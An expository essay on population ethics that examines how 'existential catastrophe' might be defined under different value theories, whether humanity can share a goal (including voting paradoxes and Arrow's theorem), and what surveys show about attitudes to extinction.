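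But suppose a quadrillion other people with a welfare of 1 exist whatever we do. Raising the welfare of the ten billion to 2 now increases the average by about 0.00001, while creating a trillion new people increases it by about 0.0005. With a large enough background population, average utilitarianism ranks options almost as an additive theory would if it valued each new life by how far its welfare exceeds the background average.

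How large the background must be depends on the options. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are much larger than the present human population, because they include past people, animals and perhaps distant civilisations. The quintillions of insects and other animals alive at any recent time, if they have welfare, would far outnumber a trillion new people, but not 10^32.

Some bounded curves also never become nearly straight. The tanh curve levels off so quickly that, however much wellbeing already exists elsewhere, stagnation would still add about 95% as much value as expansion. Both additions would be minute, but Greaves's test depends only on their ratio. A defender of the bounded view could choose such a curve, but *Beyond Existential Risk* objects more generally to ceilings on the value of the universe. It argues that they absurdly make the best action today depend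 on how well ancient societies or aliens have fared.

The defender could instead apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this can rank one option above another even if the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

### A future with negative expected value

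On the suffering-focused view in the example, both futures with people in them are worse than extinction, and expansion is the worst because it spreads suffering furthest. The expected value is −53, and half of that is −26.5, so an event qualifies as a catastrophe if it destroys more than −26.5 of expected value.

An event is a catastrophe under this test unless it raises expected value by at least 26.5. An event that changes nothing again qualifies, because it destroys 0, which is more than −26.5. A reform that raises expected value from −53 to −33 also qualifies, because it destroys −20. Certain stagnation destroys −43 and does not qualify, but only because it raises expected value by 43.

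Greaves's verbal definition, which refers to losing a large fraction of expected value, agrees with the inequality about how large a loss must be if humanity's future has positive value. If the value is negative, the two give opposite results, because dividing both sides of an inequality by a negative number reverses it. As a fraction of −53, the loss is 0 from an event that changes nothing, 81% from certain stagnation and 100% from extinction. The verbal definition therefore counts stagnation and extinction as catastrophes, although both are great improvements on this view. Certain expansion is the worst outcome on this view, but it does not qualify because its loss of 47 units is −89% of −53.

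These failures confirm Greaves's warning that her benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. One possible repair is to ignore the minus sign in −53 and require a loss of more than half of 53. An event that makes expansion certain then qualifies. Extinction does not, nor does an event that makes stagnation certain or one that changes nothing. These results fit the suffering-focused view. The repair fails if the expected value of the future is close to zero, because even a trivial loss will then exceed half of it.

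*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) suggests we may be in that position. On the strong form of its thesis, we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad overall, so we should consider the two equally likely, and its expected value is zero. The main evidence is the poor record of long-range forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, for example, found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead.

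This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of the distant future, but a weaker reason to assume equal odds. Future people will probably prefer happiness to misery and have some power to bring it about, and we can believe this without predicting any particular event. *Axiological Cluelessness* itself presents the strong form as only plausible, and defends with more confidence a weaker form, on which we are ignorant enough that our decisions should take our ignorance into account.

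Humanity's survival can also have negative expected value for people who give no special priority to suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers views on which value has an upper limit but no lower limit. Making a wonderful world ten times larger may not make it much better, but making a hellish one ten times larger plausibly makes it about ten times worse. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a happy society in one system is already close to the upper limit, the worst attainable future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. A one in 10^22 chance of that worst future would then be enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

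Much less extreme numbers have the same effect. If the bounded view in the example also included a 1 in 10,000 chance of a future worth −100,000, the expected value would fall from 7.7 to about −2.3. The test would then fail for someone who thought both expansion and stagnation were excellent.

Greaves notes that people with person-affecting views may also doubt that extinction is enormously bad. These views are concerned, roughly, with how well things go for people who exist anyway, not with adding more people. If extinction is bad only for those now alive, the benchmark is positive but small. A plague that painlessly killed 60% of them would destroy more than half of what extinction would destroy, so it would satisfy the inequality even if the survivors rebuilt civilisation within a century.

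### Views on which most surviving futures fall short

*No Easy Eutopia* examines how much of the attainable value humanity is likely to achieve if it survives. It defines a "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one worth at least half as much. A moral view is "fussy" if mostly-great futures have a probability below about 1% on that view, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. On an "easygoing" view, mostly-great futures are easier to reach.

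Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the total view fussy because, on that view, a mostly-great future would have to use most of the resources humanity could ever reach. It would also have to use them in a very specific way, because the best uses probably produce far more value than almost any others. Their evidence includes a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next most intense.

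*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill co-wrote and published a few months later, leaves open whether the best uses of resources are so exceptional. It notes that many sensations grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a narrower range of experiences. It also warns against confusing possible uses of resources with likely ones. For example, almost every way of arranging matter fails to produce a working car, but General Motors is still likely to make one. If the best uses are not exceptional, a civilisation that filled most of the reachable universe with ordinary happy people could be mostly great on the total view.

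A view that puts a ceiling on value can still be hard to satisfy. Suppose people settle 10^22 star systems, and all flourish except one, which contains only misery. One way to evaluate this future is to put a ceiling on the good and a matching floor on the bad, then add the two. If one happy system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling, one miserable system is enough to get more than halfway to the floor, so the future achieves less than half of the attainable value, however well the other systems do.

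If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the miserable star system hardly matters. This view is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find one of its implications strange. If good and bad cancel out across millions of galaxies, adding one happy star system can turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

They also offer a simple model in which the value of the future depends on several things all going well, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected value is only about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, one in a thousand scores above about 0.48, and only about 1.5% reach half of that 0.48. High scores would be more common if success in one factor made success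 in the others likelier, for example if free societies also tended to be happy and diverse.

On a fussy view, most futures in which humanity survives lose most of the attainable value unless people deliberately aim for the best ones. A definition that measures loss against the best attainable future would therefore class nearly all of these futures as existential catastrophes. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses illustrative figures of an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one.

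Suppose, for simplicity, that every surviving future is worth exactly 10% of the best attainable value. The probability of existential catastrophe is 20% if the term covers only extinction and similarly worthless futures, but 100% if it covers every future that loses more than half of the best attainable value. Greaves's test instead compares the expected value after an event with the current expected value, which is 8% of the best. An event that guaranteed a typical surviving future would raise the expected value to 10%, so it would not be a catastrophe under this test.

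The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* objects that it is odd to call an outcome an "existential" catastrophe if civilisation lasts until the end of the universe but has less welfare than we imagine it could have had. MacAskill largely avoids this problem by reserving the term for a near-total loss of value. He treats smaller shortfalls separately, as a lack of "flourishing".

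His approach still has a surprising result on the total view. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live freely and happily, without war or environmental destruction. In one of its illustrative comparisons, this world is worth 0.8 on bounded views but only 0.0001 on an unbounded one. A total utilitarian who accepted that figure and counted near-total losses as catastrophes would have to class this utopia with extinction. They could reply that this sounds absurd only because we consider how good the world would be for its inhabitants and overlook the far larger population that might have existed instead.

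### Replacement by flourishing successors

People who agree about how much each life is worth may still disagree about whose lives count. Suppose humanity gradually stops having children, and conscious, intelligent machines take its place and fill space with lives as rich and happy as those in the expansion future. Expected value rises from 503 to 1,000 on the total view, but falls to 0 for someone who values the future only if it continues human life.

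Greaves argues that humans are special because of their intelligence and high degree of sentience, so from an impartial point of view, their replacement by beings with both qualities need not be a catastrophe. The same is true if the successors felt nothing themselves but created large numbers of other beings who lived well. *No Easy Eutopia* similarly defines extinction as the end of humanity without a morally valuable successor. But it also describes a future in which digital beings gain the vote, outnumber human voters and come to control most of society. Even if humans survived, this future might lack almost everything worthwhile on moral views that give special importance to human values.

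More information about the successors might not settle the disagreement, since both sides can already agree that the successors are conscious and on how happy they are. Who counts also affects the benchmark in Greaves's test, which uses "humanity" in the broad sense that includes such successors.

If she meant only *Homo sapiens*, and happy successors were likely to follow, extinction would destroy little value by impartial standards. If it reduced expected value only from 503 to 480, any event that permanently destroyed more than 11.5 units (half that loss, or about 2% of the total) would be an existential catastrophe.

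## Whether humanity as a whole can have a goal

If humanity had a goal of its own, a definition of existential catastrophe could use it as the standard of value, and differences between people's views about what is valuable would matter less. A company can aim at profit even if few of its employees care about it. Several philosophers have described something like a common human goal. To serve as the standard, that goal would have to rank one future above another and belong to humanity, not only to the people who describe it.

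### Adams's shared human project

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a discussion of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Robert Adams (1989) made one of the strongest claims that humanity has a shared project. Parfit was looking for a principle that would tell us which outcomes are better when our choices affect who will exist. Adams doubted that we can compare whole futures with entirely different people in them as better or worse overall. He preferred to start from people's attachment to the human future, which he saw as a vast project, or a "network of overlapping projects", that the human race generally shares.

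The project includes the hope for a more just, rewarding and peaceful society, the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, and the development of the arts. It also includes the cultural traditions people belong to, which are shaped by accidents of history and ethnicity, and people's interest in their children and grandchildren, who they hope will have children and grandchildren of their own to care about.

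Adams thought we have reason to favour a policy to the extent that it advances these projects. He considered "quality of life" too abstract a measure, partly because it ignores how a population came to be as it is. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns recounts a case from the philosopher Johann Frick that illustrates the difference. In it, human beings continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch without knowing that the previous one existed. They might be as happy as we are, but nobody could inherit a tradition or take up an earlier scientist's question. On Adams's view, most of what we care about in the human future would be gone.

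On Adams's view, a future can therefore be bad even if people survive and are happy in it. The view is less helpful when a policy advances one part of the project but harms another, for example by speeding up science while wiping out a hundred local cultures. It also can't easily provide the numerical values that Greaves's test needs, since Adams doubted that we can even rank whole futures.

"Overlapping" is also a weak relation. A physicist may share the pursuit of knowledge with a Jesuit astronomer, who may share a religion with a farmer, while the physicist and the farmer have no project in common. All three need humanity to survive, but that doesn't give them a common purpose, any more than needing the same roof gives one to the tenants of a building. Some projects oppose each other. If two missionary religions each hope to convert the whole world, one can succeed completely only if the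 other fails, although extinction would defeat both.

Adams's views show how far participants in the project can disagree about the best future. Arguing in Parfit's terms, he suggests that adding people beyond some number N, at the same level of well-being, doesn't make the outcome better. With four billion people alive, he found it hard to see the value of having more "just to be vessels for additional happiness". He and a total utilitarian, who would easily see that value, could work together for science, justice and their grandchildren and still disagree about whether to settle the galaxy.

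A defender could reply that people can share a project without sharing a goal. The inhabitants of a city maintain its streets, courts and schools for many different reasons, and each may owe the city some loyalty. A shared project of this kind may be all Adams needed, since he wanted a reason to care about the human future rather than a way to measure it.

He also held that people are morally required to care about the project, but he left the argument to another paper. His claim is therefore partly about what people do care about, which surveys can test, and partly about what they ought to care about. Someone who wants humanity to die out peacefully is an exception to the first part, but is not evidence against the second.

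### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described a similar attachment in 1978. He denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he still thought it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were unfinished. According to *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023), Bennett regarded this as a personal preference, which others may share, but he did not claim that they should.

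Knutzen looks in Bennett's idea for reasons that would apply to everyone. He distinguishes projects that people can complete, or at least bring closer to completion, from activities they can only continue. Science is a project in this sense because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature, but art probably is not. After visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." Extinction would therefore leave science unfinished in a way that it could not leave art. Knutzen adds that completing a project has value only if the goal is worthwhile in itself, so a climber has no reason to reach the top merely because she has started.

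Knutzen thinks relieving hunger and creating just institutions may be more urgent than exploring space, but he does not count them among his reasons for continuing the human story. They give us reasons to treat people well if people exist, but not to ensure that people exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to ensure that they do. Knutzen's case for survival thus rests on a narrower set of aims than Adams's project, which includes the hope for a just society.

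Knutzen compares a future in which humanity lasts a long time with little cultural achievement to one in which it dies out sooner but reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer future contains more welfare in total. He considers the shorter one more meaningful and thinks this gives us some reason to choose it. But he leaves open how much welfare we should give up for meaning, so he can't say which future is better overall.

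Even the ranking by meaning is open to dispute. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) applies to humanity the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects. On this view, art and the protection of human rights count as well as science, and people never finish either. Suppose humanity completes science in the year 3000 and dies out the next day. Knutzen's appeal to unfinished business would give no reason to regret the extinction, though there might be other reasons. For Masny, humanity would have lost perhaps millions of years of meaningful art and moral effort.

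A reviewer asked Knutzen, "Whose business is unfinished?" For much of history, science was open only to privileged classes in a few cultures, who sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's projects. Knutzen replies that "humanity's business" is a placeholder for all human business "of the right kind". He says the loss of a project can be bad even if not everyone shares it, and science at least has very wide appeal. If two worthwhile projects conflict, deciding between them is a further question of justice.

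This reply makes his position easier to defend, but it means giving up the claim that humanity has a common goal. Knutzen doesn't need humanity to be a collective entity. A runner in a relay race can want her team to win without believing that the team has value beyond that of its members. If he is right, completing science is part of a correct goal, and people who don't care about science are overlooking something valuable. Calling science humanity's business gives someone who doubts its value no further reason to value it.

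### What a group needs in order to have goals

But the relay team does have a goal, and perhaps humanity could have one in the same way. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) sets out conditions for group agency, in line with the account that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit published in 2011.

On this account, an agent pursues its goals flexibly, in response to what it registers about its surroundings. A robot that sets fallen cups and bottles upright is a simple agent because it adjusts its movements to the size, shape and position of each object. A sunflower that turns towards the sun is not an agent.

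Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together for a goal that each of them has, but they are not yet a group agent. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff, because the group has no procedure for making plans. A company, church or club has one and keeps it when its members change.

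The members of a group agent must also go along with what the group requires of them. They have to do so knowingly, unlike bees in a hive, but not necessarily by choice. An employee who would starve without her job is still a member of the company. The group also needs a voice to guide it, which may be an authorised spokesperson or a position that the members construct by some procedure. With such a voice, the group can make commitments and keep them.

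By these standards, humanity resembles the strangers on the beach. Many countries worked together to eradicate smallpox, but nobody could have inferred from this how humanity would respond to a proposal to replace itself with machines. Governments and international organisations can be agents in their own right, but none has the authority to choose a long-term future for the species. Most people also do not knowingly take part in any organisation of humankind.

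Humanity might become a group agent for the first time under a permanent world dictatorship. The regime would have a spokesperson, procedures for making plans and several billion members who knew what it required of them, and Pettit does not require members to participate willingly. Humanity's goal would then be whatever the regime aimed at, and by that standard the takeover would count as a success. A group's having a goal is therefore not enough to make that goal a suitable standard for judging the group's future.

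Humanity might have duties even if it has no goals. Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, argues that considerations about agency are not a good reason to doubt that everyone can have obligations collectively. For example, strangers on a beach plausibly ought to save a child in danger even before they have organised themselves. Everyone might likewise have a collective obligation to prevent extinction. But to extend this duty to every existential catastrophe, we would still need to know which futures count as catastrophes.

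### Ord's civilisational virtues

In *The Precipice*, Ord treats humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time" (quoted in Sandberg 2025, *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*). On this view, humanity's character can help or hinder its flourishing, and Ord calls traits such as patience civilisational virtues. He allows that these virtues might matter morally in themselves or might just be useful for diagnosing humanity's weaknesses.

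Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, concedes that "humanity is not a coherent agent", because people disagree deeply and constantly compete. He replies that the same is true of all collective agents, and that we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. But on Pettit's account, humanity differs from a company because it has no board to settle its position, not because its members disagree. A company's directors may disagree bitterly about building a factory, and the company still has a position once the board has voted.

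Ord's comparison works better for interests than for goals. A newborn baby has an interest in being vaccinated without wanting to be, and humanity might similarly have an interest in surviving without aiming at anything. But to say what is in the interest of either, we need some idea of what makes the baby's life or humanity's future go well. For humanity, the shared goal was supposed to provide that standard of value.

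The same essay compares humanity to an adolescent, since a typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old. Parents often restrain a teenager because they expect her to be grateful as an adult. Ord acknowledges that humanity has no such guardian. Humanity could also mature into many different futures, and the people living in each might approve of the choices that led to it.

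Sandberg argues that a civilisation can have virtues its members lack, just as a crew can navigate a naval vessel that no sailor could navigate alone. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive, long-range structure that is highly coordinated across time and space. He grants that critics can dispute whether humanity is coordinated enough today, but says a single human civilisation may emerge later.

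Humanity's virtues, if it has any, won't tell us what it should aim for. Sandberg tentatively defines a civilisational virtue as an acquired trait that produces good outcomes or is good in itself, so anyone who applies the definition must already know what is good. Patience and self-discipline, like technology, are useful for almost any goal, and patience would probably help a tyranny last longer.

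### Who "we" are

Critics suspect that talk of "humanity" and "we" hides differences between people. Finneron-Burns applies Ord's phrases "our future" and "our potential" to herself, since she is one of the people they cover. At forty, she could expect to live about forty-three more years, and she did not expect to make scientific discoveries or sing at the Royal Opera House in that time. She concludes that Ord is writing about something separate from the individuals who make it up.

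Her own definition of humanity has the same feature, and she points out that the good of humanity can then conflict with the good of individuals. If climate change threatens extinction, preventing it may require people to give up many things they enjoy, and perhaps to suffer. Some people would make these sacrifices and others would benefit, but the word "we" can make this look like one person saving for retirement.

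She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if everyone led a wretched life, even if human beings survived. It would also end if artificial intelligences replaced us, however well they lived. Bostrom, by contrast, includes beings who no longer belong to our species, and suggests that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. People who value different things define humanity differently, so we can't identify humanity first and then ask what it wants.

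*Calamity Theory* criticises existential risk research, drawing on existentialism and on Michel Foucault's work on the political control of life. It links efforts since the nineteenth century to maximise "ideal" bodies with a norm of the human as white, able-bodied, economically productive and sexually reproductive. On this view, reducing existential risk makes sense only through confronting concrete suffering, such as that caused by colonialism, racism and sexism.

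This history is a good reason to be suspicious when a small group announces a goal on everyone's behalf. It doesn't show that people have no goals in common, since those who suffered under colonial rule may want humanity to survive as much as anyone else does. The critique itself relies on a collective "we" when it calls for consent and collective decision-making "at a planetary level", possibly through a kind of planetary government that people have yet to invent.

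### Why voting need not produce a common goal

A planetary government would need a way to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and voting is the obvious candidate. Suppose the world consists of three groups of equal size, which rank three futures as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Expansion into space | Stable Earth | Posthuman successors |
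| Group 2 | Stable Earth | Posthuman successors | Expansion into space |
| Group 3 | Posthuman successors | Expansion into space | Stable Earth |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer expansion to a stable Earth, Groups 1 and 2 prefer a stable Earth to successors, and Groups 2 and 3 prefer successors to expansion. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

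Holding the votes one after another would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the order. If people first choose between expansion and a stable Earth, expansion wins and then loses to successors. If they first choose between a stable Earth and successors, a stable Earth wins and then loses to expansion. If they first choose between successors and expansion, successors win and then lose to a stable Earth. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

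No value function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to assign expansion a higher value than a stable Earth, a stable Earth a higher value than successors, and successors a higher value than expansion. Greaves's test could not use majority opinion as its standard in this case, and there would be no "best attainable future" against which to measure humanity's potential.

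Cycles don't always occur. If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. Real preferences aren't random. With random rankings, though, cycles become more common as the number of options grows, and there are far more than three possible futures.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. It concerns any rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and returns a single ranking for the group. All the rankings may include ties, but they must be complete and consistent, so that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. With at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more), no rule meets all four of these conditions:

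- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers.

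Majority voting meets the last three conditions but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. A points system always produces one but violates independence. Suppose five people each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the futures as Group 1 does, and two rank them as Group 2 does. A stable Earth gets seven points and expansion gets six. If the two then move successors from second place to last, expansion gets eight points and wins, although nobody has changed how they rank expansion against a stable Earth. Under this system, people's opinions about posthuman successors could determine whether replacing expansion with a stable Earth counts as a loss.

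Arrow's theorem applies only to goals that a rule constructs from individual rankings, so it doesn't rule out a correct goal. It also doesn't rule out a reflective shared goal, because if reflection led everyone to the same ranking, the group could adopt that ranking.

Voting on the reasons for a decision, instead of on whole futures, can also lead to inconsistency. Suppose everyone agrees that humanity should expand if and only if expansion would be peaceful and a peaceful expansion would be worth the cost. A third of people accept both claims, a third accept only that expansion would be peaceful, and a third accept only that a peaceful expansion would be worth the cost. Each claim has a two-thirds majority, but two thirds of people also reject expansion. List and Pettit proved a general theorem about such cases in 2002.

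One way to avoid Arrow's result is to consider how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the groups score the three futures out of ten:

| | Expansion | Stable Earth | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 19 |

Successors now win clearly. But if Group 1's preferences are actually three times as strong, its scores should be 30, 12 and 0, and expansion wins with 32. The method therefore needs a common unit for different people's preferences. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences without a common unit is not enough to escape Arrow's conclusion.

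Preferences about the distant future are especially hard to measure in a common unit. A total utilitarian may insist that expansion matters far more than anything the other groups care about. Putting everyone's preferences on the same ten-point scale gives each group a roughly equal say, which may be fair, but it rejects the utilitarian's claim without measuring how much more is at stake.

Another way out is to restrict the range of preferences. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles disappear if people can arrange the options along a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Suppose we order the futures by how much each changes humanity's present way of life: a stable Earth, then expansion, then successors. Groups 1 and 3 fit Black's pattern, but Group 2 doesn't, because it likes both ends better than the middle. If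 Group 2 instead preferred expansion to successors, expansion would beat each of the other futures by two to one.

People might come to share such a line through discussion, even if they still disagreed about the best point on it. But futures differ in many respects, including how many people live, how free they are and whether they are human at all. Group 2 might consistently believe that human beings should stay on Earth and that, if anyone leaves, it should be beings gentler than us. Reordering the line would not help, because the middle option on a shared line cannot be anybody's last choice, and each of the three futures is somebody's last choice.

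A group could instead settle for an incomplete ranking, placing one future above another only when every member does. Suppose we add extinction to the list and all three groups rank it last. The combined ranking would then place expansion, a stable Earth and successors above extinction, but would not rank them against one another. That is enough to agree that extinction would be a loss, but not to say how large the loss would be or whether permanent confinement to Earth would also be a loss.

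## What surveys show about shared values

The three groups in the voting example agreed only that extinction would be the worst outcome. Surveys of real people have covered moral rules, social values and the end of humanity, and they measure different kinds of agreement. People may agree on rules of conduct, such as not stealing from neighbours; on means, such as health and safety, which help with almost any plan of life; or on final ends, the things worth having for their own sake. A definition of existential catastrophe needs agreement on final ends, because a healthy and law-abiding society could still lack most of what some people think makes a future good.

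### Moral rules in 60 societies

Agreement is broadest on rules of conduct. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

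The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write of the societies they study, rather than interviewing anyone. Their search covered 60 societies in six regions of the world and returned 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The three settled their differences by discussion and ended with 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who reportedly admired open theft as a sign of dominance, although in seven other paragraphs they approved of respect for property.

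The method accounts for some of this near-unanimity. The coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and the archive had evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours for the average society. Still, the search could have found a society that condemned one of the seven but found none, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that moral rules vary without limit.

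Agreement on these rules doesn't give people a common goal, partly because several of the rules require each person to favour their own side. The coders' list of ways to help one's group included going to war to defend it, so two peoples who both value loyalty may be fighting each other because of a rule they share. The rules can also conflict within one society. Curry and colleagues found nine cases in which helping one's family conflicted with helping one's group, and agreeing that both are good doesn't settle which should take priority.

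The rules also leave most questions about the long-term future open. Both a permanent dictatorship and a free civilisation spread across the galaxy could enforce loyalty, property rights and respect for superiors.

### National values over forty years

The World Values Survey asks people about their values roughly every five years. According to *Work Motivation*, which uses its data, local organisations interview at least 1,000 people in each country, mostly face to face, and the survey represents almost 90% of the world's population.

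*The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes how the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use the results to place countries on a map with two dimensions. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritise equality, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

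*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed 406,185 survey responses collected from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022, and found that values had moved further apart. Some social scientists had expected countries to converge on the values of Western democracies as the world became richer and more connected. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike, and countries with similar incomes per person held similar values throughout the period.

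Much of this evidence concerns means rather than final ends. Security is useful for almost any purpose, so people in a poor country may emphasise it because they have less of it, not because they ultimately want a different kind of life. Tolerance is closer to a final end. If some people see a tolerant society as part of a good future and others see it as a sign of decay, they will judge some futures differently.

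The divergence is compatible with the agreement on moral rules, since two countries can both approve of helping relatives but disagree about tolerance. It is also a divergence between countries, and disagreement within them could have grown or shrunk over the same period. But the divergence is evidence against the idea that contact between societies is already producing a common outlook, and it gives some reason to doubt that agreement found today will last.

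### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's comparison between two wars to members of the public. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse.

The researchers then asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. In the control group, only 23% of them chose the difference between the second and third, so most disagreed with Parfit, as he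 had expected.

Other participants saw altered versions of the question. One replaced the people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. A fourth, the utopia version, said that this future would be "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

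| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims, and that a catastrophe killing 80% of humanity would already kill most of the people who would die in an extinction. The zebra and sterility versions weaken that focus, although the effect of sterility in the US sample was not statistically significant. The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order, 17% of the British control group and 34% of the student control group. Some of them may have misread the task, while others may not consider extinction the worst outcome.

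The utopia results come close to showing agreement on a final end, since a large majority in every group thought that losing a future that is better in every conceivable way would be worse than losing four fifths of the people now alive. But readers can each judge what is "better" by their own standards. The description leaves out what technology people have and whether they ever leave Earth, so a transhumanist can imagine digital minds among the stars while an anarcho-primitivist imagines clean rivers and small bands of hunters. The two can give the same answer without wanting the same future.

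### Why extinction is bad, and how much it matters

Later surveys found slightly less agreement that extinction is bad, perhaps because they offered a middle option. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither. Of 185 Americans surveyed in 2022, 69% answered "bad", as did 70% of 143 people in China in 2023 and 66% of 251 Americans in 2024. In each sample, between 6.5% and 9.1% said it would be good.

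These minorities are small. In the 2022 sample, 13 of the Chinese participants and 12 of the Americans thought extinction would be good. But the unanimity rule from the voting example could not rank survival above extinction even for these few hundred people, though a majority vote could.

People who agree that extinction would be bad may also have different reasons. The American participants gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The loss of progress would also count against a permanent return to hunting and gathering, but pain would count against it only if the return involved painful deaths. On average, participants thought even a painless extinction would be bad, so pain can't have been their only objection.

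How much priority people give to reducing extinction risk varies with the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of the 2022 American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When the 2024 sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But in 2019, 183 Americans rated work on extinction risk as more important to fund than areas such as health care and education.

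The rankings are better evidence about means than about final ends. A person may rank health care above extinction risk because she cares more about people now alive, or because she thinks that extinction is unlikely or that governments can't do much about it. In the 2022 American sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median chance that respondents said would make preventing it the top priority was 30%.

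### Happy lives and the size of the population

The total view and its rivals disagree about final ends. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments that tested this disagreement directly, with 5,776 people, all from the United States. In one, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, neither happy nor unhappy. They rated the effect of adding one person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no difference. The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. On average, then, participants considered adding the happy person about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. Narveson's neutrality about making happy people, which moral philosophers generally find intuitive, was not the typical view.

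That result seems to favour the total view, but another experiment is evidence against it. In that experiment, 402 people chose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. Everyone in both would be equally happy. On average, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, and 10 million to one million. But they slightly preferred one billion to 10 billion, and their median ideal population was 1.5 million. Bostrom's estimate of the lives at stake on Earth is based on a population more than 600 times as large.

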